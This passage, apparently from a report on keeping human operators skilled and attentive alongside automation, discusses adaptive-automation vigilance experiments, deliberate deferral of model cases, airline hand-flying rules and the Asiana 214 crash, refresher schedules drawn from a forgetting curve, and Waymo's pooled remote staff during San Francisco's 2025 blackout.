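*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) includes conference papers that apparently describe the same experiment and give its percentages. All three groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures before the manual period. In the ten minutes after it, the first two groups detected 60% on average, while the third detected roughly 30%. The difference shrank over the remaining half hour.

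Handing the task back only to people who had detected less than 57% of failures worked about as well as handing it back to everyone. Organisations could therefore leave alone the operators who are still monitoring well, provided they can measure this. Artificial errors would let them do so, because they would know how many each operator had missed.

Experienced pilots also benefited from a period of manual control. In another comparison in the same collection, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand and about 55% of failures when they supervised the automation. In a further experiment, pilots who had a manual period detected significantly more failures afterwards than pilots who did not.

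The researchers also tried a second manual period, 30 minutes after the first began. Detection improved again, and was significantly better overall after the first manual period than before it. They concluded that repeated manual work could sustain the benefit, though they tested only two repetitions.

The manual period may help partly by giving the operator many events to catch in a short time, but the number of events alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a closely related experiment in which 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The automation left either two or seven of them to the participant, while someone doing the task by hand would have faced all 16. As long as the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who had to catch seven monitored no better than those who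 had to catch two.

Any interruption may also have helped. Mackworth restored his observers' attention with a telephone call, and the comparison group in this experiment had neither a break nor a change of task. To isolate the effect of manual control, researchers would have to give another group a ten-minute interruption unrelated to the engines.

### The cost of switching

Each time the system hands a task back, the operator has to take it over and later give it up again, which could itself cause mistakes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested this with 24 young adults. People did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, worked for ten minutes with one of the tasks automated, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. Performance after the automated period did not differ significantly from performance before it, or from that of a group without automation.

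Each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harmful effect. Participants used the automation for only ten minutes at a time, and the researchers noted that longer periods might have different effects. The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, took over after hours of automated flight.

Preliminary results from another experiment in Morrison's collection suggest that more frequent switching worsens performance. People could automate a tracking task for two minutes at a time, and switched between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes.

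People who were struggling might have asked for automation more often, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers partly addressed this by imposing each person's sequence of switches on someone else, with a warning before each switch. The harm appeared smaller when people controlled the switching themselves. An operator might therefore benefit from choosing when to take a batch of returned cases, although someone whose attention has faded may not choose to.

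Switching should matter less for single cases such as X-rays, where the operator has little to catch up on. Returning cases in a batch, rather than scattering them through the day, would mean fewer switches and would more closely resemble the ten-minute period that was tested.

### The price of a live case

When a model returns a case it could have decided, the operator may decide it worse than the model would have. If an operator in the invented example catches 35% of the 270 silent errors, as participants did before the manual period, about 176 errors get through. If the organisation copied the schedule with two manual periods, the operator would work by hand for ten minutes in every 30, equivalent to deciding a third of the model's 9,000 cases.

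The model would keep 6,000 cases and make 180 silent errors. If the operator now caught 60% of them, 72 would get through. The team's total errors would fall only if the operator made fewer than about 104 mistakes on the 3,000 returned cases, an error rate of about 3.5%. The model's error rate on those cases is 3%, so the operator would have to be almost as accurate as the model. Returning fewer cases would give the operator fewer chances to make mistakes, but the experiments don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

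Much of this loss is avoidable when a decision can wait. The model can still produce an answer, which stays hidden until the operator has decided. If the two answers differ, the operator or a colleague reviews the decision. This should catch many of the operator's mistakes and may also expose silent model errors that nobody was looking for. It would not work for manual flying, where every control movement takes effect immediately.

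How much accuracy is lost also depends on which cases are handed back. Under the learning-to-defer rule, the operator and the model are about equally likely to be right on a case at the boundary between the operator's cases and the model's. Returning cases just on the model's side of that boundary therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, whatever their value as practice. These cases tend to be difficult, though, so they would not restore the easy examples that Nash and colleagues think radiologists need for calibration. A random selection would include easy cases, but it would reduce accuracy more wherever the model is much better than the operator.

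Handing back cases at random gives the operator little practice with very rare ones. If one kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000 and the model receives 10,000 cases a month, that kind arrives about once a month. If the model hands back a random 5% of all cases, the operator gets one of that kind about every 20 months. Artificial cases could provide one every week.

Artificial cases also have known answers, so the operator can learn from each mistake immediately. For a live case, the correct answer may arrive months later or never, and agreeing with the model does not prove the operator right. Old cases with confirmed outcomes would have some of the advantages of both. A radiologist could read last year's mammograms, including those of women who later proved to have cancer, without risk to a patient. This would still take time, and the radiologist might recognise a memorable image.

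### A 2026 proposal for deliberate deferral

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind framework for dividing work among AI agents and people. To preserve people's skills, it suggests that a system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving them tasks that the system would otherwise have assigned elsewhere. It does not specify how many tasks, or how often.

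In the 1996 experiment, returning a task to the operator improved attention for a while, but the experiment did not test the effect on skill. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn describes the evidence that flexible automation preserves manual skill as preliminary and notes that it came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Most cases that a model defers call for judgement instead.

A useful trial would randomly assign operators to receive different numbers of returned cases for several months, then test all of them without the model. Measuring their performance only on the returned cases would not show whether better results came from greater skill or easier cases. The returned cases could also serve as the occasional accuracy checks that Mou and colleagues suggest.

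Tomašev and colleagues also suggest asking experts to explain their judgements or to describe in advance how a decision might fail. This would make it harder to approve a case without thinking, but it takes time. They warn that people asked to check too many cases may start approving them by habit, so a system should require the most effort on uncertain or important cases. An organisation that added artificial errors, returned cases and written explanations all at once could also lead people to approve cases by habit.

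For junior staff, they propose choosing tasks slightly beyond what each person can do. An AI system would track the person's progress, provide a partial solution at first and gradually withdraw its help. Unlike ordinary deferral, this would give trainees cases suited to their level. The partial solutions would have to leave the trainee the step that needs practice. Otherwise, trainees might learn as little as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had AI write their code.

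## Scheduled hand-flying and refresher training in airlines

Airline pilots can take work back from the automation at any time by switching off the autopilot. Since 2013, regulators in the United States and Europe have encouraged airlines to let pilots do this to keep up their skills, but they have mostly let the airlines decide how much hand-flying pilots do.

### Advice and binding rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload was low. It also warned that pilots on long flights with relief crews might get little practice, because more pilots share each take-off and landing.

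The FAA was more specific in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It recommended that pilots periodically hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, and possibly the whole flight. It wanted airlines to allow hand-flying both with and without the flight director and automatic thrust, and to let the captain decide when conditions were suitable. But it advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline had scientific evidence for them.

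An FAA advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats this advice in more detail and adds that airlines should plan how pilots regain their skills after an absence. The FAA's website lists the circular as active.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a bulletin first issued in 2013, encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights. EASA notes that the FAA suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations, but EASA calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. It also reports that European airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

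Two kinds of US rule are binding, unlike these documents. The first requires airlines to train pilots in a list of manoeuvres flown by hand, including recovery from a stall and the loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident. The FAA published the newer requirements in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The second, section 121.439 of the US aviation regulations, requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in their aircraft type within the past 90 days. Take-offs and landings in an approved simulator count.

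| Document or rule | Binding? | Amount of practice | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA alerts, 2013 and 2017 | No | None set | The airline |
| FAA circular, 2022 | No | None set | The airline |
| EASA bulletin, revised 2025 | No | None set | The airline, partly from flight data |
| US training rule | Yes | Listed manoeuvres, no monthly hours | Check pilots, under FAA oversight |
| US recency rule | Yes | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | The airline, under FAA oversight |

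The recency rule sets a low practice floor, a minimum amount of work guaranteed to each operator in a given period. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study landed at least twice as often as the US minimum and still flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The long-haul pilots met the licence standard on average, so the rule may be enough to keep landings acceptable. But it requires no practice in navigating without the computer or diagnosing a failed instrument.

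Regulators were concerned about those cognitive skills when they set other recency limits. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article about Casner and colleagues' study, reports that a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues guided the regulators. US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more of the cognitive skills that faded in the experiment.

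### How much pilots fly by hand

Senior FAA officials have estimated that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. According to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, no industry-wide analysis supports that figure. The estimate is also a poor guide to how much any one pilot flies by hand. The remaining 10% would be six minutes on a one-hour flight but an hour on a ten-hour flight, far more than a pilot gets by engaging the autopilot soon after take-off and disconnecting it shortly before landing.

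The auditors visited nine US airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed their data to find out how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of those restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice. But its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments, so the policy allowed little or no hand-flying in practice.

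Training did not clearly make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly manually. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Examiners who allow this learn little about how well those pilots fly manually.

The inspector general found that the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had led to more hand-flying. The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to the manoeuvres in its new training rule. It did not explain how it knew these would be enough, so the auditors left the recommendation open when they published the report.

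In a 2020 survey by the International Air Transport Association, which Leonidov cites, 96% of pilots considered strong manual skills essential for safety, and 55% said they had very limited opportunities to fly by hand on routine flights. Pilots may judge their opportunities differently, so the survey can't replace flight records, but it suggests that encouragement alone had not given many of them regular practice.

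### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall while landing in good visibility at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying was experienced but still training as a 777 captain. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was much too high. He selected an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster, but the autopilot began a climb towards a higher altitude already set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, into a mode that did not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

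At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have broken off the approach. According to the investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots. He added thrust, but by then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

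The pilot told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. FlightGlobal reported that he was "astonished" it had not maintained speed, and that other pilots of the 777 and 787 had shown a similar lack of understanding. He had taken over control of the speed without knowing it. If the handover had been announced, he would have known to watch the speed and add thrust himself. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruise, and it came too late to help on an approach.

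Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. At a normal descent of 700 feet a minute, that leaves less than a minute and a half of hand-flying per landing. A pilot who landed three times in 90 days would meet the US recency requirement with little more than four minutes of hand-flying on approach. For the first time outside a simulator, the pilot of flight 214 was also making a visual approach without an electronic signal showing the correct descent path, and his simulator practice had not resembled the situation he met.

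The NTSB concluded that if the Asiana pilot had flown the 777 by hand more during training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. In its letter to Asiana, the NTSB (2014) recommended more manual flight in training and on passenger flights, but did not specify how much.

The kind of hand-flying also matters. A pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on practises steering but still relies on the autothrottle for speed, which could even strengthen the belief that the autothrottle always works. Flying with the autothrottle off makes pilots watch their speed and feel the effect of thrust, which the pilots of flight 214 needed to do. The FAA's list of combinations includes hand-flying with the autothrottle off, but an airline that counted only hours with the autopilot off would not know whether its pilots had practised it.

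More practice might also not have taught the pilot when the autothrottle stops controlling speed, because that is knowledge of the system. The NTSB separately asked the FAA to have Boeing improve its training on autothrottle modes and to require airlines to use that training. Asiana placed more of the blame on the design. KQED reported the airline's argument that the autothrottle should have kept controlling speed, and that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

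The Asiana accident is weak evidence that a practised pilot lost a skill through disuse, because this pilot was new to the 777 and may never have acquired some of the skills he needed. The NTSB's summary, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, lists his inadequate training in visual approaches as a contributing factor, along with fatigue, poor supervision and the complexity of the automation. It does not separately list a lack of routine hand-flying. The investigators based their recommendation for more manual flight on their judgement of what he would have done with better preparation.

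### Practising the rare situation

A hand-flown landing on a clear day mainly exercises control of the aircraft. In its 2022 circular, the FAA points out that if a pilot takes over only for the final approach, with the flaps and landing gear already set, an examiner learns very little about the pilot's planning or ability to manage several tasks. A visual approach flown by hand from the start of the descent also requires the pilot to brief the other pilot, talk to controllers, respond when they change their instructions and judge when to slow down. The FAA suggests flying one from 20 miles out without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

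Routine hand-flying is practice for a normal flight with fewer aids. When an instrument fails, the pilot also has to recognise the problem, work out which information to trust and keep flying. The FAA reports a pattern of manual flying errors in accidents and incidents involving abnormal events, and relates these errors to poor cognitive skills. Routine hand-flying may still help by leaving pilots more attention for the problem, as Gillen argued, but it gives them no experience of the failure.

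Casner and colleagues' results indicate that a complete exercise would have to cover how pilots fly the aircraft after a fault, as well as whether they can diagnose it. According to the figures Werfelman reproduces, 94% of the pilots diagnosed the problem when every airspeed reading became wrong, but the same share flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Almost all of them would have passed an exercise that ended once they had named the fault.

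The FAA recommends continuing a training exercise to a realistic end. If the motor that trims the aircraft runs uncontrollably, for instance, the pilots should have to take control, find the cause, go through the checklists and land with the fault still present. Stopping once the aircraft is stable would leave out most of these tasks.

Responses learned in familiar exercises also may not carry over well to real flights, according to the inspector general's summary of an earlier NASA study. The study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), compared pilots' responses to abnormal events in the predictable form that airlines often use for training and in a less predictable form. Casner and colleagues later found that past practice with puzzling instruments did not help either.

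Both results give airlines reason to vary the failure and its timing in refresher training. If pilots know that an engine will fail just after take-off, the exercise tests how well they carry out a known procedure but not how well they recognise what has happened. Neither result shows that refresher training is useless. The later study was small and relied on pilots' own reports of their training, and fewer than half of them had practised instrument failures in their airline's refresher courses.

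### Passenger flights or simulators

Hand-flying on passenger flights lets pilots practise in the real aircraft, in changing weather and traffic, without extra simulator time. But it adds work for both pilots, because one has to steer and the other has to monitor a less predictable flight path. EASA says pilots may have to use the automation when workload is high, airspace is congested or procedures require precise flying.

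These situations have become more common. By the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automated navigation. Regulators have also halved the minimum vertical distance between aircraft above 29,000 feet, from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot there to maintain the separation. Pilots therefore have almost no chance on passenger flights to practise hand-flying at high altitude, which the crew of Air France 447 had to do.

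A small risk from live practice can add up because pilots practise far more often than they face an emergency. As an invented example, suppose a serious automation failure occurs once in 10,000 flights, and regular hand-flying lowers the chance that pilots mishandle it from 20% to 10%. The practice then prevents one mishandled failure per 100,000 flights. If pilots hand-fly one flight in ten, practice is worthwhile only if it causes an equally serious mistake less than once in 10,000 practice flights. A deviation that the other pilot corrects within seconds would not count.

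EASA wants airlines to use their flight data to monitor the number, size and pattern of deviations when pilots fly by hand, and to adjust their policies accordingly. This would measure the drawbacks of live practice quite well, but it would be much less useful for measuring the benefit, because the failures pilots practise for hardly ever happen.

In a simulator, pilots can practise handling failures they may never meet in flight, without endangering passengers. It is the obvious place to train for stalls and false airspeed readings, and airlines could also use it for much of the ordinary hand-flying practice. In 2014 Airbus announced that pilots learning to fly its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before using the automation.

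Whether simulator training is enough on its own depends on how much of the skill transfers to real flights. The 2013 study gives reason to doubt scripted exercises more than simulators themselves. Flight 214 is a similar reason for doubt, since its pilot had practised visual approaches in a simulator under different conditions. A simulator session that surprises the pilot and includes the surrounding work might transfer better. But the pilot would still know that something is likely to go wrong, and would not have just spent eight quiet hours on autopilot.

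The FAA recommends practising hand-flying both on routine flights and in the simulator. Routine flights can give pilots frequent practice at controlling the aircraft and managing an approach, provided the crew switches off the aids it wants to practise without. Simulator sessions can then concentrate on situations that are too rare or too dangerous to practise with passengers aboard. Airlines whose pilots mostly fly long-haul in busy airspace have to provide more of the ordinary practice in the simulator.

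### A schedule from a forgetting curve

To choose an interval between sessions, an airline needs an estimate of how fast pilots forget. Leonidov assumes that they lose a constant share of their remaining skill each month:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt),

where R is the level of skill, t is the number of months without practice and λ is the rate of loss. If skill must not fall below a share m of its starting level, the longest permissible interval is ln(1/m) / λ. Leonidov sets m at 80%.

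Leonidov's result depends on a monthly rate of skill loss, λ, that nobody has established for airline pilots. He credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30% loss of cognitive skill over four months, but they tested their pilots only once, so they could not have measured a loss over time. The four-month figure comes from the 1971 experiment. His calculation then uses a loss of 50% instead of 30%, which makes λ about 0.17 and the permissible interval 1.3 months. With 30%, λ would be about 0.09 and the interval 2.5 months. For hand control he assumes a λ of 0.05, which gives an interval of about 4.5 months.

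The table shows the skill that remains just before each session, if every session restores it fully.

| Months between sessions | Hand control | Cognitive skill, 30% loss in four months | Cognitive skill, 50% loss in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 3 | 86% | 77% | 59% |
| 6 | 74% | 59% | 35% |
| 12 | 55% | 34% | 13% |

Leonidov proposes basic hand-flying in a simulator every three months. He calls this interval adequate, but at his own rate of skill loss, cognitive skill would fall to 59% in that time, well below the minimum he sets. (The intervals recommended in his table are about twice as long as his formula allows.) He schedules dedicated sessions on navigation, planning and monitoring only once or twice a year, although these skills fade fastest on his curve. He also wants to add cognitive exercises to other sessions and encourage practice on passenger flights,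 which would reduce the problem by an unknown amount.

If cognitive skill falls 30% in four months, five sessions a year, about ten weeks apart, would keep it above 80% of its initial level. Each session should include navigation without the flight computer and an unexpected instrument failure, followed by a complete approach and landing. Hand control needs only three sessions a year on this curve, so airlines could leave more of that practice to routine flights.

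The five sessions have to be spread out. If a pilot did all of them in one month and none for the next eleven, skill would fall to about 37% before the next course, compared with 81% under the even schedule. Research on learning has also found that people generally remember material longer when they spread out their practice. If each refresher slowed later forgetting, the airline could gradually lengthen the intervals. The exponential curve leaves out this slowing because its rate of loss never changes.

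The schedule also depends on other assumptions. If pilots lost 50% in four months, their skill would fall to 66% between sessions, and they would need ten sessions a year to stay above 80%. If they forgot at the slower rate but each session closed only half the gap to full skill, they would eventually start each interval at about 84% and end it at 68%. The calculation also assumes that pilots get no useful practice between sessions, which is too pessimistic for hand control but may be about right for responding to a failed airspeed indicator.

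The forgetting curve is not linked to accident risk, so retaining 80% of a skill does not mean having an 80% chance of handling an emergency. The 80% limit is also a convention. An airline could measure its own rate of forgetting instead of assuming one by giving pilots an unannounced failure at the start of each simulator session, before any refresher, and varying the interval between sessions from pilot to pilot. The results would be the kind of evidence the FAA wants before an airline sets a quota, and pilots who forget faster than average could come back sooner.

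## Driverless cars that send rare requests to shared remote staff

Companies that run driverless cars can send requests from the whole fleet to a small remote staff. Each car seldom needs a person, but each operator may handle many requests in a shift. This gives operators more practice without lowering the model's coverage. Airlines can schedule more practice for each pilot, but they cannot pass one crew's rare handovers to another crew.

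The best-documented example is Waymo, a division of Alphabet that runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

### From request to answer

When a car reaches a construction site where the cones could mean either that a lane shifts or that it ends, it may send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's cameras and see a 3D picture of what the car's software has detected. The agent may answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested path.

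Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds". The car's own software stays in control during that time and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If the car loses its connection, it should find a suitable place to pull over. When a stopped car cannot resume by itself, Waymo can send roadside staff to drive it away.

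Waymo says its agents give advice and never drive. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, disputes this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. Which description fits depends on the request. If a car waits to proceed until an agent confirms that it may, the agent has in effect made the decision. If the software resolves the situation before the agent replies, there was no handover.

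Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only advice and requires that a truck stay safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

### How much practice pooling provides

An invented example shows the effect of pooling. Suppose each car sends a fixed number of requests a day, an agent spends 30 seconds on each, and agents work in three eight-hour shifts.

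| Requests per car per day | Per shift, one agent per car | Per shift, one agent per 40 cars | Time between requests with 40 cars | Share of shift spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 13 | 36 minutes | 1% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 67 | 7 minutes | 7% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 267 | 2 minutes | 28% |

If each car sent one request a day, an agent with a single car would get one every three shifts. An agent shared by 40 cars would get about 13 per shift, which would provide regular practice but still leave most of the shift empty. Long waits matter less here than for Mackworth's observers because the system announces each request.

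The ratio of 40 cars to one agent is close to Waymo's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Fewer than 3,000 are on the road at any moment. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. With the same staff, that would be 64 cars per agent, but Waymo may have hired more agents since February.

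*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none of the seven companies investigated would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and argued that the raw number means little because the software resolves most requests without human help.

We don't know how much practice the agents get, but the staffing gives a rough clue. If each car sent one 30-second request a day, 3,000 cars would generate 25 hours of work a day. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 1,680 hours a day. Either the cars send far more requests than that, the average request takes much longer, or the agents spend most of their time waiting or on other duties. Some do have longer jobs, such as dealing with the police after a collision. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

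Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, and that it will adjust staffing to match. Pooled staff are an advantage here, because the company can assign more cars to each agent as requests fall. In a cockpit or a car with its own driver, better automation leaves the same person with less to do. If the fleet grows from 3,000 to 4,488 while requests per car fall by a third, 70 agents still get about the same total number. But those requests may be harder, because the software presumably learns to handle the easy ones first, as with the X-rays that Nash and colleagues discussed.

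### Rare kinds of request

Remote staff can handle many requests and still get very little practice at a particular task. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and checking whether cars are clean doesn't prepare staff for a collision.

Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and sends the most complex events to a senior team based in the United States. This specialisation concentrates rare cases on fewer people. If the fleet had three serious events a day and 70 agents on duty shared them equally, each agent would handle one about every 70 shifts, compared with about every seven shifts if seven specialists took them all.

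Some situations are too rare for even shared staff to get practice from real requests. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stranded on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. All practice for that task therefore has to come from training, as pilots' practice in stall recovery comes from the simulator.

For other tasks, training supplements live work. Waymo's agents practise on recorded events, pass a test before they take live requests of each type, and recertify every six months. Team leads review samples of their answers and coach them monthly. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. These rules compare well with the US requirement that pilots make three landings in 90 days, but Waymo's letter does not mention a minimum number of live requests of each type that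 agents must handle.

Waymo has not published how accurate its agents are. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guide to good practice, but that does not show whether busy agents answer better than idle ones. Waymo could find out by giving all its agents the same recorded events and checking whether accuracy varies with the number of similar requests each agent had recently handled.

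### Eight hundred cars in a blackout

Sharing remote staff works on ordinary days because cars usually need help at different times. If a fleet sends an average of 100 requests a minute and the cars' problems are unrelated, the number will rarely exceed 130. But a single event can affect every car in a city.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also send a request to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog and late answers added to the congestion.

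Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 times someone had to retrieve a car manually. It also found that at least three cars had obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

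A shared staff can quickly fall behind. Suppose, for example, that 800 cars each drive for two minutes between dark signals, send a request at every signal and wait for the answer. Seventy agents who need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. Once a queue has formed, each car gets an answer only every 800 / 140 = 5.7 minutes, so it drives for two minutes and then stands still for 3.7. With 140 agents, each stop would last less than a minute. The actual staff also helped cars in other cities, but the cars may not have sent a request at most dark signals.

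San Francisco supervisors wanted Waymo to have more staff available in emergencies. If those people were always on duty, the pooled requests would be split among more agents, and each would get less practice. Doubling the staff in the first row of the earlier table would cut each agent's requests from 13 a shift to fewer than seven. A reserve of people who normally do other work would avoid this, but its members would be out of practice when an emergency began.

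To reduce the number of requests, Waymo gave its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections with less confirmation. In the example, halving the requests would shorten each stop from 3.7 minutes to 1.7 without new staff. But the software now decides some cases that a person used to check, and any mistakes it makes there will be silent errors.

A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that in November 2026, after several cars had stalled in heavy rain, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. This precaution is sensible for forecast storms, but a company could not take it before an earthquake,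 which would come without warning.

Researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman have proposed further permit requirements for companies with large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful test would be to have hundreds of cars send requests at once, because a company's average response time is a poor guide to how it would handle that many requests.

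### Wrong answers and missing requests

Practice doesn't prevent every error by remote staff. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is credible when the car's own sensors detect the danger, as with the cyclist, but less so when the car sent the request because its software could not interpret the scene. The software then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

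One question in the report is whether the agent had a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, although Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars drive. An agent who misunderstands a rule may repeat the mistake for many cars, and frequent practice will correct it only if someone points it out. Waymo does this for the answers it samples for review.

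Pooling also gives agents little time to understand the situation. A driver who has been in the car for an hour knows that a fire engine passed two minutes ago, but a remote agent may have been looking at a street in another city and has only the video and a few seconds. Waymo's staff don't monitor its fleet between requests, but Zoox's do, which might give them more context.

If a car enters a construction zone or makes another error without sending a request, the remote staff don't know about it, however well practised they are. In October and early November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes, according to TecnoAndroid, and California barred the cars from its freeways.

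### Where a vehicle can wait

A car that needs advice must be able to wait for it safely. Markey's report criticises the companies for differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels less than three metres in the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports for its overseas centres. It would travel another 112 metres if the agent then took ten seconds to answer. Latency could be dangerous when someone is steering remotely, but when an agent only gives advice, the agent's thinking time matters much more. Both delays are tolerable if the car is stationary.

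Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. At the kerb, it can wait for an hour. At an intersection, its passengers may be safe, but it may block an ambulance. On a freeway, the car itself may be in danger.

A car's request for help also has to reach the remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage disrupted mobile networks. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discussed the possibility that the cars had lost all contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account of a backlog implies that many requests got through. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car without a connection.

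Finally, the agent must be able to understand the problem remotely. Video usually shows which lane a row of cones closes, but it may not convey what a police officer is shouting or how deep the water on the road is.

Airlines already have shared staff make decisions that can wait and that involve flights the staff have been following. When Markey compared remote agents to airline dispatchers, Waymo objected that dispatchers monitor a flight for its whole duration and help route it around bad weather. A change of route can often wait several minutes, and a dispatcher who has followed the flight already knows much of the situation.

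Unlike a driverless car, an airliner cannot pull over in an emergency. The closest equivalent is level flight on autopilot, which is unavailable when the autopilot has failed. On Air France 447, a pilot on the ground would have had about 45 seconds to receive the request over a satellite link from the middle of the Atlantic, understand the situation, and persuade or replace the pilot at the controls, with the same unreliable airspeed readings as the crew.

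Pooling would also have given the ground team little practice with that failure. It was so rare that even one team serving every aircraft of that type would have handled very few cases.

In a simulator study that NASA published with the FAA in 2017, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two and rated safety lower, although they handled the failures they met. In 2025, after a research project on letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone, EASA concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Neither project measured how well a ground pilot shared among many aircraft could replace the second pilot in the cockpit.
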